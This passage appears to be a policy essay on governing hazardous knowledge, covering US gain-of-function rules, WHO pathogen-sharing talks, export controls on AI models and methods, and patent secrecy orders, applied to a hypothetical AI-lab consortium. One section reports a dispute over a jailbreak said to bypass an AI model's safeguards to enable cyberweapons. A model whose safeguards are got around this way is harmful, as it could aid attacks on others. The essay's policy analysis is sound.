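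The government issued its first general policy on such research in the last week of March 2012, as the board was meeting. A project came under review if it used one of fifteen listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and might produce one of seven listed effects. These included making an agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. If the funding agency judged a project to be dual-use research of concern, it had to work out a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from their papers, or it could classify the work or stop funding it.

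NIH found 785 projects that used a listed agent or toxin and designated only ten of them as dual-use research of concern. Seven of the ten were on influenza. The list thus gave officials a manageable number of projects to examine.

A 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions their own review duties, and guidance in 2017 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The government merged these rules into a single policy in 2024. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a workshop where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other specialists discussed the new policy. Participants supported its aims but found its terms so vague that two institutions could apply them in opposite ways. One said that the people in charge "literally don't know how to apply this". The policy had not yet taken effect, so participants were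 describing problems they expected.

The planned change never took effect. Institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the start date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that "gain of function" is a broad term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are harmless.

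### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), drops the list of agents and covers work with any biological agent. It keeps the seven effects almost unchanged. The biggest difference is that the new policy forbids funding dangerous work, which agencies could usually fund under the old rules if they managed the risk.

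It restricts two categories of research, dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern", but agencies may still fund part of each after a review.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven effects, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: work that could potentially have such a result | Only after an independent review to ensure that it falls outside the ban |
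| International: work in a "country of concern", or work abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| International: other risky work in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

The researcher first judges whether a project might fall under the ban and must confirm that judgement in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. A single independent body for the whole government then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors declared no problem.

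Researchers must keep checking whether their work may be dangerous gain-of-function research after it begins. If it may be, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions must also report such research once a year if someone other than the federal government funds it.

An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected result can bring the same penalty. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act over a false declaration.

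The policy has much less force over publication. It includes information hazards among the serious harms reviewers should consider. A project's safety plan can include limits on sharing information or early notice to a journal. Journals need only "consider" extra review for worrying papers, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks.

The policy also places few limits on artificial intelligence. The ban applies when researchers plan to make an organism they designed on a computer. It does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The White House will set up a group to monitor the field. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that some experts fear AI tools could help people develop deadly pathogens. The exemption protects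 a great deal of useful software, but it leaves the design of dangerous agents largely uncontrolled.

### Control before the experiment or before publication

One advantage of reviewing research before it starts is that nobody can leak a result that does not exist. By the time the board saw the H5N1 papers, the viruses were in freezers and the authors, editors and reviewers already knew the methods, so the government could only ask them to keep quiet. If a funding agency reviews the work beforehand, it can refuse to pay for it. The board concluded that officials should look for such problems early, well before anyone has written a paper.

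Early review requires someone to predict what the research will find. That would have been fairly easy for the H5N1 experiments, which were designed to find what would make the virus more transmissible. Unexpected discoveries are much harder to predict, which is why the 24-hour rule matters.

The government also cannot use funding to control people who do not need its money. The policy only encourages wholly private institutions to follow its rules, with a warning that not doing so may affect their chances of federal funding later. A general ban would need a new law. Participants in Gillum and colleagues' workshop had the same worry about the 2024 policy, and feared that research might move to less regulated places.

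AI companies pay for most of their own research, so the threat of losing a grant would have little effect on them. A consortium would need to be able to withhold something else its members wanted. For instance, if the twenty laboratories shared a large data centre, they could require a review before anyone used it to test a method that might greatly reduce the cost of training.

### Scientists' objections and the government's defence

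Even some scientists who want stricter rules fear that the new wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to scare people away from infectious-disease research altogether. Both spoke to reporters for an article that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 carried in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

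The projects already on hold give these critics a good argument. Officials suspended 40 in 2025, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Others are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen, 虎嗅网 reports. The projects remain on hold under the new policy, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the pause will last until the agency settles its own requirements.

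The policy's wording adds to the difficulty. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect one with "a non-trivial likelihood", which the policy doesn't quantify. A researcher who misjudges this likelihood risks losing federal funding for five years. Scientists might reasonably respond by avoiding borderline work or sending every doubtful project for review, either of which would slow harmless research.

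The government defends the new policy as an improvement. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with a single clear standard. Officials also expect independent review to restore public trust, and say they do not intend to stop scientists from publishing basic or applied research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, adds that some experiments are too risky to do, and that everyone involved should be accountable for assessing the danger.

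The case for independent review is persuasive, since in 2011 NIH failed to notice the problem with research it was funding. The claim that the policy is clear is much harder to accept. It even gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. Good guidance with worked examples could answer many of the objections that the policy's text leaves unanswered.

### Duties to share viruses

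While the United States was tightening control over dangerous experiments, other rules called for laboratories to share dangerous viruses. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in 2011, countries should share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and those who receive them should share the resulting benefits. WHO treats the two duties as equally important. In December 2011, ten days after NIH announced the plan to withhold the H5N1 methods, WHO warned that such research must not undermine the framework.

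Governments are now trying to extend this bargain to other diseases. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. Its unfinished annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing would have countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that, after another round of talks in November 2026, governments said they aimed to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027.

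WHO member states have not agreed that sharing should be a legal duty. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the September talks. Many countries, most of them rich, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because scientists may find such a pathogen in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody. Several developing countries will not promise to share samples unless they are sure of benefits in return, including during smaller outbreaks.

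Negotiators have also argued about which pathogens to include. They now lean towards combining a list with a risk assessment for new or altered pathogens. Most rich countries want the definition to stay open-ended, while many developing countries want fixed limits so they know what they are promising. The United States has dropped the list from its own policy and now judges risk instead, so there is still no agreed method in biology.

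The twenty laboratories could easily have the same quarrel. A member that discloses its discoveries will expect the others to do so too, and will notice if one of them withholds a valuable method for safety reasons. An arrangement like Urenco's black-box supply could ease the quarrel, because members would still benefit from methods they aren't allowed to see. Without one, each time a member withholds a method, even justifiably, the others have a reason to share less.

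### Would biology's rules work for AI?

The old American policy relied on a list of agents, and AI has no comparable list. Relatively few biologists handle Ebola, and an official can tell from a proposal which ones do. Most leading AI laboratories train similar models on similar chips, and a proposal for the research that led to the tenfold method might have looked ordinary.

A list of effects is more promising, since the 2026 policy does without a list of agents. A consortium could require review of any finding that greatly reduces the compute needed for a given capability or lets a model bypass its safeguards. However, few biologists try to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas almost every AI laboratory tries to make training more efficient, so reviewing all such work would overwhelm the reviewers. If the rule covered only tenfold gains, members could easily avoid it, because nine separate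 improvements of 30% also multiply to more than ten. The consortium would have to track each member's cumulative gains.

The NSABB's November 2012 report offers a test that depends less on the subject. It suggests considering restrictions on an H5N1 finding when the possible harm is substantial, the danger is near, good countermeasures are lacking, and misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials. A finding need not meet all four conditions. The tenfold method clearly meets some of them, because a well-equipped laboratory could use it at once and nobody can protect the world against it. It meets the last condition for a state that already has the chips, but not for amateurs, who lack them. Whether to consider restrictions therefore depends on whom the consortium fears. Biologists also have to decide whom they fear, though the test does not directly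 include that question.

The best argument for publishing the H5N1 methods was that the same virus might have evolved naturally, and health laboratories could use the details to look for warning signs in birds and people. This argument applies less well to the tenfold method, because publishing it would give defenders no similar way to see an attack coming.

The 24-hour rule is probably the most useful part to borrow. A researcher with an unexpected and dangerous result would stop, tell a named official, and wait for a risk assessment before anyone decided on wider disclosure. The twenty laboratories' charter requires the opposite order. But stopping an experiment achieves more in virology than in AI, because it can prevent anyone from making the virus. An AI researcher already knows the method by the time work stops, so stopping can only limit how far the laboratory develops it and how many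 other people find out.

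## How do export controls limit who may be told?

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods, which is why the Dutch dispute over the influenza papers concerned an export licence. Under American rules, an engineer can export knowledge by explaining it to a colleague at the next desk. A consortium with members in several countries would have to deal with export law whenever it shared a secret.

### When a conversation counts as an export

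The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and knowledge that also have military uses. Under these rules, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), lists formulae and spoken communications among the forms technology can take.

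The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says that technology is "released" when someone discusses it with a foreigner or lets one inspect it. A release inside the United States to a foreign national who is not a US permanent resident is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory abroad that releases the technology to an employee from a third country makes a "deemed reexport".

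The State Department runs a stricter set of rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control "technical data". The federal regulation *§ 120.33 Technical data* (eCFR) defines this mainly as information required to design, make, operate or repair defence articles. It excludes general scientific and mathematical principles commonly taught in schools and universities, but includes any information covered by an invention secrecy order. The ITAR also count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, as JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* explains. A researcher who gave up Indian citizenship to become French is French under the EAR, but both French and Indian under the ITAR.

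The tenfold method would normally fall under the EAR because it is not specific to weapons, but that alone would not mean people needed a licence to discuss it. Exporters can usually send technology that is not on the Commerce Control List without a licence, except to embargoed countries or barred parties, or for prohibited uses. No entry on the list clearly covers a general method for training AI. But BIS can quickly impose a licence requirement by putting an item in a temporary class while it decides how to treat it, or by writing privately to one company.

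### How secrecy brings research under control

University scientists rarely have to consider these controls, because the Export Administration Regulations exempt fundamental research. The exemption covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results lose the exemption once a researcher, institution or company decides to restrict them.

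Suppose that an American university laboratory in the consortium finds the tenfold method and plans to publish it. Its researchers can tell anyone about it. If the security officer then orders them to keep quiet, that order makes the method subject to the EAR, and any later conversation about it with a foreign member could need a licence.

Research can also lose the exemption if it must be reviewed before publication. The EAR allow a short delay to protect patent rights, a sponsor's check for its own proprietary information, and the internal review systems of federal laboratories. A consortium committee with the power to withhold dangerous findings fits none of these exceptions, so members that accepted its authority in the charter would arguably have given up the exemption before they discovered anything. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, an American national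 laboratory, states that a team also loses the exemption if it accepts limits on its members' citizenship.

The exemption returns once the restrictions end. The EAR also treat research as intended for publication if it goes through voluntary review by the U.S. government and the researchers release it as the review allows. A consortium could use this provision, but it would have to give the U.S. government final approval over the release of every member's discoveries, which the French and Indian members would probably resist.

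Losing the exemption matters less to companies, because it never covered their trade secrets. They are free to discuss those secrets with foreigners only because no licence is required.

### The tenfold method in three countries

Suppose an American member laboratory has found the method and kept it secret, and BIS requires a licence for every foreign destination. The charter still obliges the laboratory to tell a French member and an Indian member.

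| Who tells whom | What the EAR call it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| The American laboratory tells the laboratory in Paris or Bengaluru | Export | A licence for each country |
| An American researcher tells a French or Indian colleague in California | Deemed export | A licence, unless the colleague is a permanent resident |
| The French laboratory tells the Indian one | Reexport | Separate authorisation |
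| The French laboratory tells its Indian employee in Paris | Not a deemed reexport, if the conditions are met | The laboratory must itself be authorised, and the employee permanent |
| The French laboratory tells its Chinese employee in Paris | Deemed reexport, unless further conditions are met | A French security clearance, or screening for foreign ties and a non-disclosure agreement, among other safeguards |

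A foreign laboratory can tell its Indian employee about the method more easily than its Chinese one because India is on A:5, a list of favoured countries that also includes France. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) added India to the list. To qualify, an employee must hold only nationalities from the list. Sending the method to France or India still requires a licence, even though both countries are on it.

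If the French member makes the discovery, American law applies only if the method draws on controlled American technology. For a transfer to India, that technology would have to make up more than 25% of the method's value. There is no obvious way to measure this share. If an American idea supplied a twofold saving and French work a further fivefold saving, the American share would be 30% on a logarithmic scale, but the regulations define the share by value, and a lawyer could defend many other figures.

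The French laboratory would also create a problem by telling its American partner, because the EAR apply to everything in the United States, whatever its origin. The American laboratory might then need a licence to repeat the French secret to the Indian member, even if French law let the French laboratory tell the Indian member directly. Members would soon start telling American laboratories last for this reason.

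### Why publication is the easy way out

Unclassified technology stops being subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once somebody publishes it. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, posting it on a public website counts as publishing, and so does sending a manuscript to foreign editors or co-authors in order to publish it. The rule explicitly covers algorithms.

Perversely, an American laboratory may need a licence to tell one trusted colleague in Bengaluru about the tenfold method in confidence, but it needs none to post the method online, where every covert project can read it. The exemption makes sense for old knowledge, since a licence cannot protect what anyone can look up. But it also lets a researcher who is tired of waiting for a licence lawfully publish a new discovery, which can do far more damage than sharing it privately.

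The arms rules are stricter here. Under the ITAR, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a general release put technical data in the public domain only after a government department or agency had approved the release. The EAR also have exceptions that keep some encryption software, and certain files that let a machine make a gun, under control after publication. BIS could try to add a similar exception for dangerous training methods, but it would probably have to defend it in court.

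A case from the 1990s suggests how courts might treat a free-speech challenge to export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, could be protected speech. It found that the licensing scheme restrained publication in advance, gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards such as prompt review by a court. The court then withdrew that opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the panel decided.

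Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but not the same chapter in electronic form. An appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution protected his code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, because the rules had changed. The EAR still treat printed encryption code more leniently than electronic code.

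These cases would help a researcher who wanted to publish the tenfold method. A description in plain English is more obviously speech than a program is, and a licensing scheme without deadlines or access to a judge would be vulnerable to a court challenge. But neither case settled how much danger would justify a ban, and the government would have a stronger argument for restricting a method with immediate military uses than for restricting a student's encryption program.

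### The order against Anthropic

The United States first tried to control AI models themselves, rather than chips, in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule restricted the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not export such weights to the most restricted group of countries. Outside the most trusted countries, only companies headquartered in one of those trusted countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Because France was in the trusted group and India was not, a French member could have kept the weights in a secure Indian data centre, but the Indian member could not.

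The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, so here too publication ended control. It did not cover algorithmic insights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

A year later the same administration went much further. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need an individual licence to export or transfer either model, or to release it to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

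The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could bypass Fable's safeguards and make a cyberweapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S.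 Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

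The partial release was a form of tiered access. Officials chose the organisations and gave access to their foreign staff too, so nobody needed a separate licence for each nationality. Two weeks earlier, the same officials had treated a Canadian employee of Anthropic like any other foreigner.

### Was using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can impose this requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company.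 It had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually sales to particular buyers.

The military intelligence provision is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for concern about foreign spies, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds.

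The claim that customers receive an export when they use a model is even more doubtful. They send a question and get an answer, but never see the weights or the code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

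The government's best reply is that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, as American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing model access to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison is fair, but the companies' complaints suggest that distillation is more than a theoretical risk.

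The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for published software, since it had made the models widely available. This is hard to reconcile with the other objection, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it to them either. But the government has a similar difficulty, because it must argue that millions of subscribers received enough of the model for it to count as exported but not as published.

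Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face and thinks it applies best to the model's weights. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees could handle the weights, and showing controlled technology to a foreign employee is an ordinary deemed export. He also thinks some of the model's answers might count as technology, for example if they helped someone build hacking tools. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if the safeguards did not work, which was in dispute.

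An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. Companies therefore still have to take the government's threat to control access seriously, even though the legal theory behind it has little support.

The order also did not go through the State, Defense and Energy departments' review of ordinary licence applications, as BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such letters did not require that review. His explanation answers only part of a letter to Lutnick from four members of Congress from both parties, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They had also pointed out that the 2018 act prescribes an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler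 explained the use of a private letter, but not why the government could skip those steps while relying on that act.

### Could an order cover an algorithmic insight?

Lutnick's order controlled two models and access to them, but not Anthropic's training methods. An order controlling a method would avoid the weakest part of his case, which is that it stretches the meaning of "release". A researcher who explains the tenfold method to a foreign colleague plainly hands over information.

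BIS would still have to show that the method was necessary to develop an item it controls, and it had never treated an AI model as such an item before June. It would also need to link the method to foreign military intelligence or follow the procedure for emerging technologies. These arguments look easier to win than the one about access, so the government could probably restrict a secret insight, though it cannot restrict a published one.

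Enforcing the order would be much harder. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic could at least turn off its servers, but friends can share a three-sentence method in conversation. If a French researcher in California discovered the method, the laboratory might need a licence to tell that researcher about later improvements. The government would also have to learn of the method before restricting it, and no American law requires a laboratory to report such a discovery.

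Still, a private letter can restrict an insight without making it public. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use its temporary class to set common technical thresholds, so that every developer knows which models worry the government. That would be fairer to companies than secret letters. But covert projects could learn what to look for from a public entry that described an insight precisely, while laboratories would have to guess which conversations were illegal if the entry were vague. A consortium could avoid this problem by giving its members' security officers the details in confidence, although some of those officers would be foreigners and might need a licence to read them.

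### Exemptions for close allies

Governments can also approve a group of recipients in advance. Under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, approved companies and government bodies in the three countries have been able since September 2024 to exchange many defence articles and technical data covered by the ITAR without a licence. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) reports more than 700 "Authorized Users" in Australia and Britain. They may exchange even classified material if they meet the security rules that normally apply to it.

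The exemption covers only transfers to or within the three countries, and it excludes a list of sensitive technologies. It also applies only to defence items, so it would not cover the tenfold method unless the method came under the ITAR. But a similar arrangement would suit a consortium better than a licence for each conversation. Governments would vet each laboratory once, list the findings too sensitive to share automatically, and let laboratories share the rest without separate licences.

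Neither the French nor the Indian member could join the AUKUS version. One commenter asked the State Department to let the partners pass unclassified items to other allies, such as NATO members, without American approval each time, but the department refused. A British laboratory that received a controlled method under the exemption would still need American authorisation to share it with the laboratory in Paris.

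## How do secrecy orders on inventions work, and what do they cost?

American export controls mostly stop applying to civilian knowledge once somebody publishes it, but patent law can block publication. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government may respond to a patent application with a secrecy order, which forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. The applicant has to tell the government how the invention works, and the government then decides who else may know. A consortium that wanted to collect dangerous breakthroughs without spreading them would need a similar arrangement.

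### From application to order

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description. Nestor notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the description must let someone with ordinary skill in the field make and use the invention. A laboratory that applied for a patent on the tenfold method would therefore give the government enough detail to reproduce it. The laboratory could not avoid this by applying abroad first, because American law requires a licence for that. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treats every application as a request for such a licence, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

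The patent office screens all applications for possible military uses. According to a union court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 25 of its nearly 9,000 examiners do this work, and they spend little more than two minutes on each application. The unions wanted to show that national security is a minor part of the office's work, so they had a reason to understate the screening.

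The examiners work from a classified list of sensitive subjects. The last readable edition dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. Nestor reports that the government blacked out almost everything in the later editions it released. The headings of the 1971 and 2009 editions both include computers, but an AI laboratory cannot know whether training methods are on the current list. An examiner may be able to recognise a warhead in two minutes, but would find it much harder to see that a small change in how a model learns saves nine tenths of the compute, unless the applicant says so.

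Defence agencies then review the applications that the examiners flag. Everyone who reads one must sign and date an acknowledgement, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, so the government has a list of readers much like Euratom's. If the government has a property interest in the invention, an order requires only that the agency's head believe disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the agency must conclude that disclosure would do harm. Once an agency notifies the Commissioner of Patents, the Commissioner has no choice and "shall order" secrecy, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* (2018).

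Secrecy orders come in three types. The mildest controls exports but lets the owner disclose the invention within the country for legitimate business. The second requires the applicant to treat the invention like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither description, including orders from agencies outside the Department of Defense. It usually forbids the applicant from telling anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the applicant's own employees.

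The type of order would matter a great deal to the twenty laboratories. Under an export order, the American laboratory could probably still tell other American members about the tenfold method. It might also be able to seek a patent in France, because the two countries have had an agreement on secret patents since 1957. *Invention Secrecy*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks these orders, lists about fifteen countries with such agreements, and India is not among them. Under a general order, the laboratory would need permission to tell any other member, or even its own engineers who had not yet heard of the method.

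### Renewal, appeal, compensation and punishment

An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. Under the U.S. Code, an order issued in wartime stays in force until a year after the fighting ends, and one issued during a national emergency until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration remained in effect for decades, so yearly renewal did not really begin until 1979.

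An applicant can ask the USPTO to lift a secrecy order, but the USPTO forwards the request to the defence agency that wanted the order. If that fails, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks applicants are unlikely to succeed, since they may not know why the government chose their invention. The USPTO expects only about five requests a year to lift an order and twenty to change one or allow some disclosure.

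Meanwhile, the applicant must keep pursuing the application until the invention is ready for a patent, and then the process stops. The applicant can then claim compensation for losses caused by the secrecy and for any government use. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest.

Inventors have difficulty proving a loss, however, because they cannot show the invention to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States*, an inventor persuaded a court in 1980 that lost financing and licensing deals could count as damage, but recovered nothing after trial because the evidence was too speculative. A 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

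Someone who knows of the order and deliberately breaks it can go to prison for up to two years and be fined up to $10,000. The government can also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then loses both the patent and any claim to compensation. Prison would deter most researchers, but the other penalties would matter little to a company that never wanted a patent and could save hundreds of millions of dollars with the tenfold method.

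The Act's main weakness is that the government screens an invention only if someone applies for a patent. A laboratory has no duty to report a method it keeps as a trade secret, however dangerous it is. If the laboratory instead publishes the method online without applying for a patent, the patent office never has a chance to object. Even an inventor who wants a patent may publish first, because American law allows up to a year to file afterwards. Nestor argues that a reform in force since 2013 made the problem worse by widening the exceptions for early disclosure, particularly abroad.

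An order also applies only to people who know about it. If another laboratory found the tenfold method independently, it could lawfully publish the method while the first laboratory was still bound to secrecy.

### How many inventions are secret?

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. New orders rose sharply that year, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

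| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The 2025 row is less certain than the others. The total and the number of private inventors come from a video by the patent attorney Steve Hansen, *Your patent sucks* (2026). The numbers of new and lifted orders come from an unsigned web page, Bikepaths' *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, but they account exactly for the change in the total.

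New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356, but most of the increase evidently came from work the government was already involved in, not from seizures of private technology. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor, meaning someone who worked without government money or support. Orders for classified inventions rose from 8 to 103, and the Navy and Air Force together requested 281 of the new orders. The figures don't show why orders increased.

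The government rarely lifts an order. At the start of 2024, 6,155 were in force, and it rescinded 40 that year, so agencies renewed more than 99% of them. Some of these inventions surely still deserve protection. But an official who lifts an order too early may have to answer for the harm, while one who renews an unnecessary order is unlikely to hear about it again. A consortium that wanted its secrets to expire would do better to have them lapse unless new reviewers gave fresh reasons for keeping them.

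Secrecy orders are still very rare. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued 1,171 of them on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. During the Second World War it issued one for roughly every 25 applications, and that programme provides the best evidence of the harm such secrecy does.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

Congress revived an earlier secrecy law in July 1940, and officials issued about 11,200 orders under it before the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross identified 8,475 of these orders in government archives for *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). By 1979, 6,353 of the patent applications covered by those orders had become patents. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after the war.

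Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with open ones. On average, a secret patent received 2.6 more citations from later patents than others from the same field and year, when the overall average was 4.6. He therefore compared inventions that had stayed secret for different lengths of time, measuring each against open patents from the same field and year. The government lifted nearly all remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months.

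Among firms without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. Gross also estimates that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference was greatest among patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-up inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the original ideas.

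Gross found no such effect in the full sample or among firms with research contracts. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable suppliers, so some of their ideas probably kept circulating. That would be encouraging for tiered access, because it suggests that sharing an invention with a limited group can preserve much of its usefulness. But Gross did not measure how often contractors shared their secrets, and contractors also had a government customer to keep them in business.

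When secrecy orders covered a large share of a firm's applications in a field, the firm was also less likely to patent in that field after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small firms and firms without research contracts. These firms may have stopped inventing in those fields, or they may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because large firms, which find it easier to rely on trade secrets, reacted less.

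Product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont show a more immediate cost. Gross searched five editions for new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. Customers may have had substitutes, so this is better evidence of lost sales than of harm to the public.

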